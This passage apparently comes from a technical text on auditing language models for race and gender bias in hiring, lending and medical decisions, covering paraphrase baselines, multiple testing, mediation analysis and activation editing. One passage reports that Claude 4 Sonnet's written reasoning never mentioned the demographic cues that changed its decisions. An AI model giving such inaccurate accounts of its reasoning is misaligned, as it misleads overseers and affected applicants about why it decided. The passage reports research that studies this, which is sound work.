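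The paraphrases are still useful in a directional test. If they had also changed 15 answers from yes to no, the model might be more likely to reject any edited application, and the result for the woman's name would be weak evidence of an effect of gender. Another safeguard is to start with women's names on half of the applications and change them to men's. A general tendency to reject edited applications would then lower the men's results as often as the women's.

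A directional test averages effects, so it can miss opposite ones that cancel, such as a preference for women in nursing jobs and for men in engineering jobs. Undirected measures such as JSD can detect these, so it makes sense to report both kinds of measure.

### Two tests of direction

The distinction matters for DiscrimEval, an early benchmark from the AI company Anthropic. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write scenarios for 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or offer someone a job. A yes always benefited the person concerned. They filled in each person's age, race and gender and recorded the probability of a yes from Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time.

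The discrimination score is the difference in log-odds between a group and white 60-year-old men. A score of +1 means that where the probability for white 60-year-old men is 0.5, the group's is 0.73. When the prompts stated race and gender, women, non-binary people and all non-white groups had positive scores, while people over 60 had negative ones. The scores for race were smaller when only a name signalled race.

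Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the scenarios in other styles, including a bulleted list, an emotional appeal and a sloppy version with typing errors. The scores varied in size but not in direction. This test applies the second of the three remedies for compound treatments, which is to try many versions and show that the effect is stable. It differs from a paraphrase baseline because each comparison is between two people described in the same style. They also measured how closely the decisions in each style correlated with the original ones, but did not use this as a baseline for the effects of age, race and gender.

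Yang and colleagues ran the 70 scenarios on two Llama models with a paraphrase baseline and found that none of 14 contrasts between groups was significant. The unadjusted effects were still large. In the bigger model, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, and changing "male" to "non-binary" raised them by 0.70. The researchers conclude that the models' response to demographic details is indistinguishable from their response to a paraphrase of the same size.

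This holds for the amount of change, but the comparison used only the five undirected measures. A paraphrase might raise the log-odds by two in one scenario and lower them by two in the next, while "Black" raises them in most. The undirected measures would treat these as similar, although only "Black" would consistently favor one group. A signed test on the same data could show whether this happened. Until somebody reports one, the result is weak evidence against a directional effect in Llama and no direct evidence about Claude 2.0.

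They ran a signed test on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen models classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from a man's to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 relative to the paraphrase. If both professions had started out equally likely, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

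The effect was very clear statistically, but it changed few answers because the models were so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely flipped them. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. In a second, smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rate was no longer significant for the smaller model, but the signed effect was just as clear.

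### When a paraphrase is not neutral

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it preserves the meaning. This is hard to guarantee in medicine, where even a small change in wording can alter how serious a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems. If the paraphrases change the meaning, some of the changed answers are justified, the baseline is too high, and a real gender effect may not exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore describe their tests as conservative.

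Yang and colleagues used Q-Pain to show that paraphrases can also push answers in a consistent direction. Q-Pain is a 2021 set of medical cases in which a model decides whether to give a patient pain treatment. The original Q-Pain paper reported racial differences in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which refused treatment most often to Asian men. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 cases, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction, but so were 18 of 28 comparisons between a case and its own paraphrase. Four of the five significant group differences were accompanied by a significant paraphrase effect.

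They take this as a sign that what looked like racial bias may largely be general sensitivity to wording. The evidence for that is limited. The versions for an Asian man and a Hispanic man differed only in the demographic details and the name, so the rest of the text cannot explain why the model treated them differently. The model's reaction to particular names could, and using several names for each group would test this. A separate signed regression is more persuasive. It found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients against the paraphrase baseline in GPT-2 or two newer Qwen models, though it too had only 50 cases.

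An effect does not have to exceed the baseline to be real, although the baseline can show that a flip rate is poor evidence of bias. A model that changes 14% of its diagnoses after a trivial rewording is unreliable, which is a serious fault in itself. If a gender swap changes only 5%, but always to women's disadvantage, the model also has a directional gender effect.

### Sampling noise

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, a rate they call the instability floor. They had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 handle 16 invented medical cases ten times each. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for the decision to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for the decision to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no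 criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

They also show why a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of equal treatment. If the probability of a yes is p for one version and q for the other, and the model answers each version once, the expected flip rate is

p(1 - q) + q(1 - p) = ½[2p(1 - p) + 2q(1 - q)] + (p - q)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two floors, and the second is the square of the effect. In the earlier example, the model says yes to Daniel with probability 0.6 and to Rachel with probability 0.5. The expected flip rate is 0.50, the sum of an average floor of 0.49 and a squared effect of 0.01. If the researcher measures the floor on Rachel's file alone, it is 0.50, and subtracting it from the flip rate leaves an estimated effect of zero.

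The direction of the flips is more informative. Daniel alone gets a yes in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5), and Rachel alone in 20% (0.5 × 0.4). With enough applications, McNemar's test will detect this difference, even with one answer per version.

Coupled generation reduces sampling noise by using the same random draws for both prompts. In its simplest form, the software draws one number between 0 and 1 and answers yes to each prompt if the number is below the model's probability of a yes for that prompt. If that probability is 0.6 for Daniel and 0.5 for Rachel, their answers differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The flip rate is therefore 10%, the size of the effect, and every flip favours Daniel. However, coupling does not remove sensitivity to wording, since a paraphrase that moved the probability from 0.6 to 0.5 would also produce a 10% flip rate.

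On MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues found that controlling only for sampling noise would have given many more positive results. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated sampling did. Twelve of those 14, including the two gender swaps, both in the larger model, were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests also used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

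### Rating, ranking and order

The form of the question can also affect the result. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a benchmark by Lukk, has models allocate charitable aid. The same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. Five recent models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in sets of four. The researchers planned 36 contrasts, making four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian with White, and women with men) in each domain and format. None of these contrasts was significant after correction.

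The models always ranked applications equally when only the name differed, so the ranking results come from a version that disguised the comparison. Each set contained applications at four levels of quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level and in each list position.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 rank positions from a planted 0.50 and 0.08 from a planted 0.10, although the uncertainty around the second figure included zero. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, which is smaller than the largest penalty in *FairFund-Bench*, 0.067. Their lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. The rating advantage for Black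 names may be real but small. In hiring it was 0.047 points, about half the figure in *FairFund-Bench*.

One of the researchers' checks nearly produced a false finding. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than applicants with White names. The Black names in this part of the study were on weaker applications, and comparing the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01. Matched applications are supposed to prevent this kind of confounding, but it occurred here because the researchers had used only some of the combinations of name and application.

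The order of the candidates can affect a model's choice more than their gender. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose the better of two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. Rozado separated the two effects by giving each model every pair twice, with the names swapped between the CVs the second time. A model that always chose the first CV would pick the woman once and the man once, showing no gender preference. If the women had always come first, the same model would have seemed to prefer women.

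Even neutral labels had an effect. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, which could be mistaken for a slight preference for men. Alternating the labels between the hidden genders removed the difference between men and women.

When the models instead rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the women's average advantage was negligible, at 0.09 standard deviations, and not significant for any single model. A forced choice between similar CVs can turn a very small preference into a decision, while separate ratings may give both candidates the same score. The relevant figure depends on whether an employer uses the model to score applicants or to choose between finalists. The forced choice may also help explain why Rozado found a preference for women while Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed ties,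 did not. But the two studies also used different models and applications.

### Many tests in one audit

Audits that compare many groups, models and formats will produce some significant results by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) made 1,386 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, up to about 69 of these would be significant on average even if race and sex had no effect.

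Researchers can correct for this in several ways. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 tests, p must be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Holm's method applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by 11 for the next smallest, by 10 for the one after, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of any false positives. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is usually less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

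In November 2026, Young and Matthews collected responses from 17 models in 24 configurations. For six cases that the researchers had written with an AI model's help, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. Most configurations also answered the 50 Q-Pain cases. The researchers either stated the patient's race and sex in the prompt or signalled them through the patient's name, and compared seven groups with White men.

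Only 25 comparisons had p below 0.05, and none remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. Applying Holm's method separately to each set of seven comparisons instead left six significant, all favouring Black patients, with pain ratings about 0.15 points higher or opioid offers about 10 percentage points more frequent. The conclusion can therefore depend on which tests are corrected together. Someone who audited only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for four of the six, could have reported a significant bias in favour of Black patients.

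The six cases written for the study could not have produced a significant result after correction. The most extreme possible outcome, all six differences going the same way, has a probability of 2/2^6, or 0.031, but Holm's method required p below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. An early version of these cases also included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models repeated that rating in every response, so the patient's race could not have affected the number they gave.

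To go beyond "no significant difference", Young and Matthews used equivalence tests, which show whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. On the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point for every group and configuration, but they could rule out differences of more than five percentage points in opioid offers for only 170 of 238 comparisons. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain, the models offered opioids to White men at least 95% of the time, so other groups could hardly have been offered them more often. These results are good evidence against a sizeable bias in these short pain ratings, but much weaker evidence about opioid offers.

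It also helped that the researchers used two names for each group in their own cases. Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of this came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, but someone auditing the model with Greg Baker as the only White man could have mistaken a reaction to one name for a reaction to race.

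They also coupled the two patients in a pair by giving them the same random seed where the software allowed it. Sharing the seed made little or no difference in half of the configurations that accepted one. They did not include a paraphrase baseline, but they ran Gemma 3 in two configurations that differed in numerical precision, software and the template around the prompt, which gives an idea of how much the technical set-up can affect the results. The share of Q-Pain responses recommending the high opioid dose differed by about 25 percentage points between the two, while the largest difference between patient groups within any configuration was just under 10 points.

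## Direct effects, proxies and qualifications

The tests described so far change a cue, such as a name, and leave the rest of the application unchanged. But gender can also affect an applicant's rating through schooling, choice of job and years of experience. Mediation analysis divides an attribute's total effect among these routes. Researchers have used it to separate the effect of applicants' qualifications from that of their names, and to identify which parts of a model respond to gender.

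### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let A be the applicant's gender, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, Y the score, and W the mediators, such as years of experience. Every applicant has two possible values of the mediators, W(1) as a man and W(0) as a woman. Y(1, W(0)) is then the score of a man with the experience he would have had as a woman. The effects are

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(1, W(1))] - E[Y(0, W(0))]
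- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, W(0))] - E[Y(0, W(0))]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(1, W(1))] - E[Y(1, W(0))]

The direct effect is the effect of changing gender while keeping experience as it would be for a woman. The indirect effect is the effect of then changing experience too. The two sum to the total effect because E[Y(1, W(0))] cancels. "Natural" means each person keeps the experience they would have had as a woman. An analyst could instead assign everyone the same experience, such as five years.

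In the earlier screener, the score is Y = 2E - 2A, and being a man adds a year of experience E. Being a man therefore has a direct effect of -2 on the score, an indirect effect of +2 through experience, and a total effect of zero.

Some researchers instead measure the indirect effect with gender held at female, as E[Y(0, W(1))] - E[Y(0, W(0))]. This gives a different answer if the screener weights experience differently for men and women. Suppose it gives men two points per year and women one, and that Rachel has five years of experience but would have had six as a man. The total effect is 12 - 5 = 7 and the direct effect is 10 - 5 = 5. The indirect effect of the extra year is 2 with gender held at male and 1 with gender held at female, and only the first adds to the direct effect to give 7.

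No experiment on people can produce Y(1, W(0)), because it combines one value of the attribute with the experience the person would have had under the other. With a language model, a researcher can submit any combination of name and experience and see the score. But the researcher still has to estimate, from data about people, how much experience Rachel would have had as a man.

### What a name swap leaves out

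Swapping the name on a résumé holds schooling and work history fixed, so it excludes any effect of gender that passes through them. The swap measures a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that passes through chosen causal paths. Here the path runs from gender to the name to the score.

For example, let B be an applicant's years of experience, and let R be a proxy, a feature that carries information about gender without stating it. R is 1 for a man's name and 0 for a woman's. The screener's score is 3B - 3R, and being a man raises both B and R by one.

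| | Woman's name (R = 0) | Man's name (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Five years (B = 5) | 15 | 12 |
| Six years (B = 6) | 18 | 15 |

A woman with five years scores 15. Had she been a man, she would have had six years and also scored 15. The total effect of gender is zero because the extra year, a qualification, adds three points and the man's name, a proxy, subtracts three. The direct effect is also zero because the formula has no term for gender. An auditor who compares the average scores of men and women finds no gap, but one who swaps names finds that a man's name lowers the score by three points. If the employer then deleted all the names, men would score three points higher than women.

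### Résumés built from population statistics

To measure the qualification path, researchers need résumés in which men's and women's careers differ as they do in reality. Changing the name on a résumé leaves the career it describes the same, and collections of real résumés rarely record the applicant's gender or race. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) therefore generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics.

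They started from survey records of working nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44. The records gave each person's gender, race, age, state and education. They took years of experience from a statistical model based on a second survey. First names came from official records by gender and year of birth, and surnames from census figures by race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers.

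Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as qualifications, and name and address as proxies. To define the effect of each, let S(b, r) be the average score of men whose qualifications are those they would have had as gender b and whose proxies are those of gender r. Then

- Qualification effect = ½{[S(1, 1) - S(0, 1)] + [S(1, 0) - S(0, 0)]}
- Proxy effect = ½{[S(1, 1) - S(1, 0)] + [S(0, 1) - S(0, 0)]}

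The two add up to S(1, 1) - S(0, 0), the natural indirect effect. (The full definition also lets qualifications and proxies influence each other.)

Each formula averages over the two orders in which the name and the qualification can be changed, because the effect of a qualification can depend on the name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 0.51 percentage points for Black names and 2.29 for White names. Changing from a weaker résumé with a Black name to a stronger one with a White name raised it by 4.60 points. Averaging over the two orders attributes (0.51 + 2.29)/2 = 1.40 points to the résumé and the other 3.20 to the name.

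The estimator has to work out averages that no group in the data shows directly. For example,

E[Y(1, W(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, w, z] P(w | A = 0, z) P(z)

where z stands for age and race and the sum runs over all values of w and z. This takes the average score of men with each combination of mediators and weights it by how common the combination is among women. Yu and colleagues train one set of models to predict scores and another to predict gender, which supplies the weights. The method is "doubly robust", meaning that accurate predictions of one kind can make up for errors in the other. They fit the models on four fifths of the data, apply them to the remaining fifth, and rotate until they have used every part. They count an effect as significant if its 95% confidence interval, based on 500 resamples of the data, excludes zero.

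Yu and colleagues had models score each résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received the résumé as text. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received it as an image, with or without a synthetic photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (gender and race) and four models per format give 120 cases. A case can fit more than one of the five patterns the researchers describe.

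| Pattern | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect when the résumé has no photo and does not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers resemble the invented screener's. Men's qualifications raised their scores by 1.63 points, while their proxies lowered them by 0.78 and the direct effect lowered them by another 0.88. The total effect was -0.03, indistinguishable from zero. When Llama scored schoolteachers, men scored about one point higher, and nearly all of the difference came from qualifications. Most total effects in the study were smaller than one point out of 100, although a small difference can still matter when an employer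 interviews only the top few applicants.

The total effects also leave out gender's effect on whether someone enters an occupation. Everyone in the data already works in the occupation, and gender influences who becomes a nurse or a construction labourer. The results therefore describe differences between men and women who entered the same job. Fawkes and colleagues raised the same selection problem about law school data.

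### A direct effect without a stated gender

The most common finding in the text-only résumés is also the hardest to explain. Using the formula above, the direct effect is

NDE = Σ {E[Y | A = 1, w, z] - E[Y | A = 0, w, z]} P(w | A = 0, z) P(z)

The part in braces compares the scores of men and women with the same name, address, education, experience, age and race. The rules build each résumé from only these variables and random details unrelated to gender, and the model sees only the résumé. The two groups' average scores should therefore be equal, so the direct effect should be zero in all 80 cases.

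Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender from names or education and then use the inference directly. Models may well do this, but it would not be a direct effect as the study defines it. If a model infers from the name "Rachel" that the person is a woman and lowers the score, the effect passes through the name and so belongs to the proxy path.

Coarse grouping is a more likely source. The estimator used broad categories instead of the details the models saw. For instance, it combined seven levels of education into three, putting associate's and bachelor's degrees together. Suppose a model gives a bachelor's degree ten points more than an associate's degree, and that 80% of the women in this category and 70% of the men have a bachelor's. The women will score one point higher on average. The estimator treats their education as equal, so it can report that point as a direct effect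 of gender.

The same thing can happen with names. Yu and colleagues labelled a first name as typical of women if more than 75% of the people with that name were women. Some names in this category belong almost only to women, while others are shared by a fair number of men, and most men in the category have the shared names. Comparing men and women within the category therefore partly compares ambiguous names with unambiguous ones. The estimator can count the resulting difference as a direct effect, although it is an effect of the name.

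Estimation error could add to this. The category of a first name nearly determines gender, so the data contain few men with women's names or women with men's names. The estimator can measure the combined effect of gender and name fairly well, but the data contain little information for separating the two. If it overestimates the direct effect, it will tend to underestimate the proxy effect by a similar amount.

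The direct and proxy effects often have opposite signs and similar sizes. For Mistral and construction labourers, the direct effect of being a man was -2.43 points and the proxy effect was +2.43. For Llama and accountants, they were +3.37 and -3.05, and for Gemini and accountants, +5.25 and -6.21. The models might have responded to names in one direction and to something else about gender in the other, but it is hard to see what else that could be with these résumés. Sampling noise alone cannot explain the pattern, since it would produce about four significant direct effects in 80 cases, and Yu and colleagues found 49.

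The total effects are more trustworthy because their formula does not use the mediators, so the grouping cannot distort them. They are also more precise. For Mistral and accountants, the confidence interval for the direct effect was nearly seven times as wide as that of the total effect. Researchers could check the proxy effects by swapping the names on the same résumés and rescoring them. They could also apply the estimator to a model with a known, planted bias, a test that Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

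A direct effect becomes possible when the résumé includes a photo, because the photo shows the applicant's gender and is not among the study's mediators. For InternVL2 and construction labourers, adding a photo raised the direct effect in favour of men from 0.14 to 7.36 points. The direct effect increased noticeably in eight of 20 such comparisons. The image generator may also have varied hairstyles, glasses and other details, so the photo is itself a compound treatment.

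### Who decides which path is legitimate

Yu and colleagues call the qualification path "business necessity" and the proxy path "redlining", after the American practice of refusing loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived. Both names come from discrimination law. No statistical method can determine which variables belong on which path, because the answer depends on the job. An address is irrelevant to a programmer who works from home, but an ambulance service might reasonably want a driver who lives nearby. Years of experience may matter a lot for a surgeon and hardly at all for a warehouse worker after the first few months.

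Researchers who classify each variable in an audit as a qualification or a proxy make a decision similar to a court's in an American disparate-impact case, where the court decides whether the employer has justified a requirement. Yu and colleagues say that their classification is only one possibility and that the fairness of a path depends on law and context. An auditor can at least publish the result under several classifications, so that readers who disagree about experience or addresses can see how much the classification changes the result.

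The legal labels also don't fit perfectly. A rule that prefers nearby applicants is neutral on its face, so disparate impact is the natural way to analyse it. A model that lowers a score because the name suggests the applicant is a woman looks more like disparate treatment, for which business necessity is no defence.

Differences in qualifications may themselves result from discrimination. Suppose an earlier employer rejected Rachel because she is a woman, so she has a year less experience than she would have had as a man. A screener that gives two points per year of experience scores her two points lower. If she is rejected as a result and spends another year out of work, the next screener scores her four points lower. Each screener may treat experience the same way for everyone, so an audit would attribute the whole gap to the legitimate path, even though it began with discrimination and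 grew with each rejection.

One reply is that the present employer did not cause the first rejection and may have good reason to want experienced staff. This is persuasive for judging that employer's conduct, provided that experience predicts performance. It is less persuasive for deciding whether a screening program used by thousands of employers makes an existing inequality worse. The total effect is more informative for that decision because it includes the disadvantage that applicants bring with them. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's total effect to be zero, with no exception for qualifications.

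In principle, it would help to divide the paths more finely, for example by separating the experience women lost through discrimination from the experience they gave up by choice. But a résumé does not record the reason for a gap, and people disagree about which choices are free. If a parent leaves work because childcare costs more than the job pays, the lost experience could reasonably be classified either way.

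### Mediation inside a language model

Researchers can also apply mediation analysis to the computation that turns the text into an answer. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates this list in a series of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons compute individual numbers. Any of these can serve as a mediator, since the text affects it and it affects the answer.

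*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach with GPT-2. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 - 1, or about 93.

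To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Both neuron values come from running the model on each sentence separately.

The total effect is more useful for comparing components than as an absolute measure of bias. If the model had given "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", which Vig and colleagues regard as unbiased, the total effect would still have been 13.1/1 - 1, or about 12, because any competent model makes "he" likely after "man".

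In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, 10 of the 144 attention heads together had as large an effect as all 144, and about 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as all of them. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3, so the 4% result does not mean that any single neuron mattered much. Vig and colleagues measured indirect effects from the original sentence, so the direct and indirect parts did not have to add up to the total, though for attention heads they roughly did.

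In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that, because of such interactions, choosing components by their individual effects can miss sets with a much larger joint effect. They searched for sets of components with the largest joint effect, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 40% of attention heads with the largest individual effects changed the measure of gender bias by 0.42, while a set of the same size chosen for its joint effect changed it by 2.75. They tested gender bias only in models with fewer than two billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

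*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that switching off individual features hardly changed how likely models were to complete stereotyped sentences. The apparent conflict with Vig and colleagues may arise because many components carry the same information, so the others can make up for the loss of any one. An auditor who tests components one at a time and finds no effect has therefore not shown that the model ignores gender.

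### Steering the representation of gender

Another method changes the pattern of activations that represents a concept and leaves the prompt unchanged. Researchers run a model on texts about men and texts about women and average the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. Researchers then add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it processes a new text. This is called steering, and it intervenes on gender as the model represents it.

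Such a direction may encode more than gender. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-2-XL complete 250 biographies from their first few words. They then shifted its activations from the pattern typical of men's biographies to the pattern typical of women's and regenerated the text, using a method that carries over information about the original random draws. The person's profession changed in 40% of cases. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier reported the same kind of side effect.

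Pona and colleagues reduced this to 4% with their own method. That method favours continuations that keep the original profession, so the low figure does not show that the steering itself affected only gender. The choice between the two methods resembles the choice between a total and a direct effect. If the model associates nursing with women, a change of profession is part of the total effect of changing gender in the model, and holding the profession fixed leaves something closer to the direct effect. Pona and colleagues do not report how often the profession would change after an unrelated shift of the same size, a comparison that would serve the same purpose as a paraphrase baseline.

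Steering can also reveal sensitivities that a name swap does not. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, even though its activations differed. When the researchers added the average difference in activations to sensitive middle layers, nearly all decisions reversed in some conditions. Gemma 3 was much more sensitive to steering toward one race than toward the other, and another model, Qwen2.5, had the opposite asymmetry.

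These reversals are not natural indirect effects, because Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the difference by 5 to 40 instead of giving the mediator the value it would have had under the other name. The ordinary name swap already included the difference at its natural size, and the approval rates stayed equal. The experiment shows that the model could discriminate if something, such as further training, amplified the signal, but it gives no reason to think that the model treated these applicants unequally.

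In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a representation of expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. Steering Gemma 2 2B toward expertise raised the share of job applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. The model's internal estimate of competence can therefore affect its decisions. The evidence that demographics alter this estimate is less clear. Fuentes and Mueller describe shifts when users mention their race, gender or income, but also report no significant differences by gender or race.

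### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The most practical use of these methods is to prevent a model from using an attribute. Telling the model to be fair may not be enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the prompt also described the company's location and culture, or said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

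Every model that developed these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also reports advantages for Black and female candidates, and a penalty for disabled ones. It traces these effects partly to alignment training, the later stage that adapts a model to human preferences. This training changed how the models represented each group.

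The models' explanations did not reveal the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams partly for her transferable skills and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. For each layer, they computed a direction u for race and another for gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. The position of an activation v along a direction is the dot product v·u, and b is the midpoint between the average positions of the two groups. The edit for each direction is

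v′ = v - (v·u - b)u

If activations for men average 4 on the gender direction and those for women average 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit sets every activation's value on that direction to 3, whether it started at 4.5 or 1.8, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Applying this edit to every token in every layer of four open models reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all tests, and usually to below one.

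The edit also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly White university such as Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference, even though its race direction came from names.

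Intervening on a direction learned from names removed most of the college's effect, so the model probably responded to the college largely through the same representation of race. A prompt edit could not have shown this. Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta and have broadly comparable academic standing, but they may still differ in prestige and academic focus, and we can't tell from the changed score whether those differences mattered. The intervention is close to Greiner and Rubin's proposal to treat the perceived attribute as the cause, except that the researcher changes the perception itself. The prompt stays identical in both runs, which also avoids the problem of wording.

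The conclusion assumes that the direction represents race and little else. A direction that also contained some of what the model associates with prestige would produce the same result. The method also assumes that one direction captures most of the information about race that the model uses. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity was spread across many parts of the models it studied, and that models differed in how much they emphasised geography, language, culture or history. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, so their results do not show whether the edit would work for other groups.

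Finally, the edited model has to behave normally in other respects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest drop for Gemma 3 12B. That model's acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The correction of bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for such changes, cannot explain the whole 13.5-point rise. Average gaps between groups were at most 12 points, so raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would have added no more than 12 points to the overall rate. The edit must also have changed something else about how the model judged applicants.

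Even a perfect edit would change only the model's response to gender, not differences in qualifications. In the example with the score 3B - 3R, the edit would remove the second term. Men and women with the same experience would then get the same score, but men as a group would go from scoring the same as women to scoring three points higher.

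## What is counted as gender

The edit that Karvonen and Marks applied removed a direction separating men's names and pronouns from women's. Whether this direction represents gender depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for at least six things:

- Identity: the gender a person considers themselves to be.
- Expression: how a person presents their gender, for instance through clothes, voice or a chosen name.
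- Sex recorded at birth: the entry on the birth certificate.
- Perceived gender: the gender other people take someone to have.
- Grammatical gender: a property of words. The German word for girl, *Mädchen*, is neuter.
- Name association: how strongly a society links a first name with men or with women.

For most people, name, pronouns, gender identity and sex recorded at birth agree, so a researcher who measures one has in effect measured the others. For some people they differ. For example, a woman who uses "she" might be named James, and someone named Mary might use "they". Elena, a trans woman whose birth certificate recorded her as male, might have her present name on her résumé but the man's name her parents gave her on her degree certificate.

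| Person | Gender suggested by the name | Gender suggested by the pronoun | Gender the person would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | Man | Woman | Woman |
| Mary | Woman | Unclear | Unknown until somebody asks |
| Elena | Woman on the résumé, man on the certificate | Woman | Woman |

Mary may be non-binary (neither simply a man nor a woman), or may be a woman who prefers "they".

A name swap works badly for all three applicants. Changing "James" to "Rachel" removes a man's name, but it also removes the mismatch between name and pronoun. Changing "Mary" to "Daniel" produces another applicant whose gender is unclear. Elena's file contains two names, which a recruiter or a model might take as a sign of fraud or a sign that she is trans. Putting her old name on the résumé would make the documents match, so the swap would measure the reaction to the mismatch as well as to the name.

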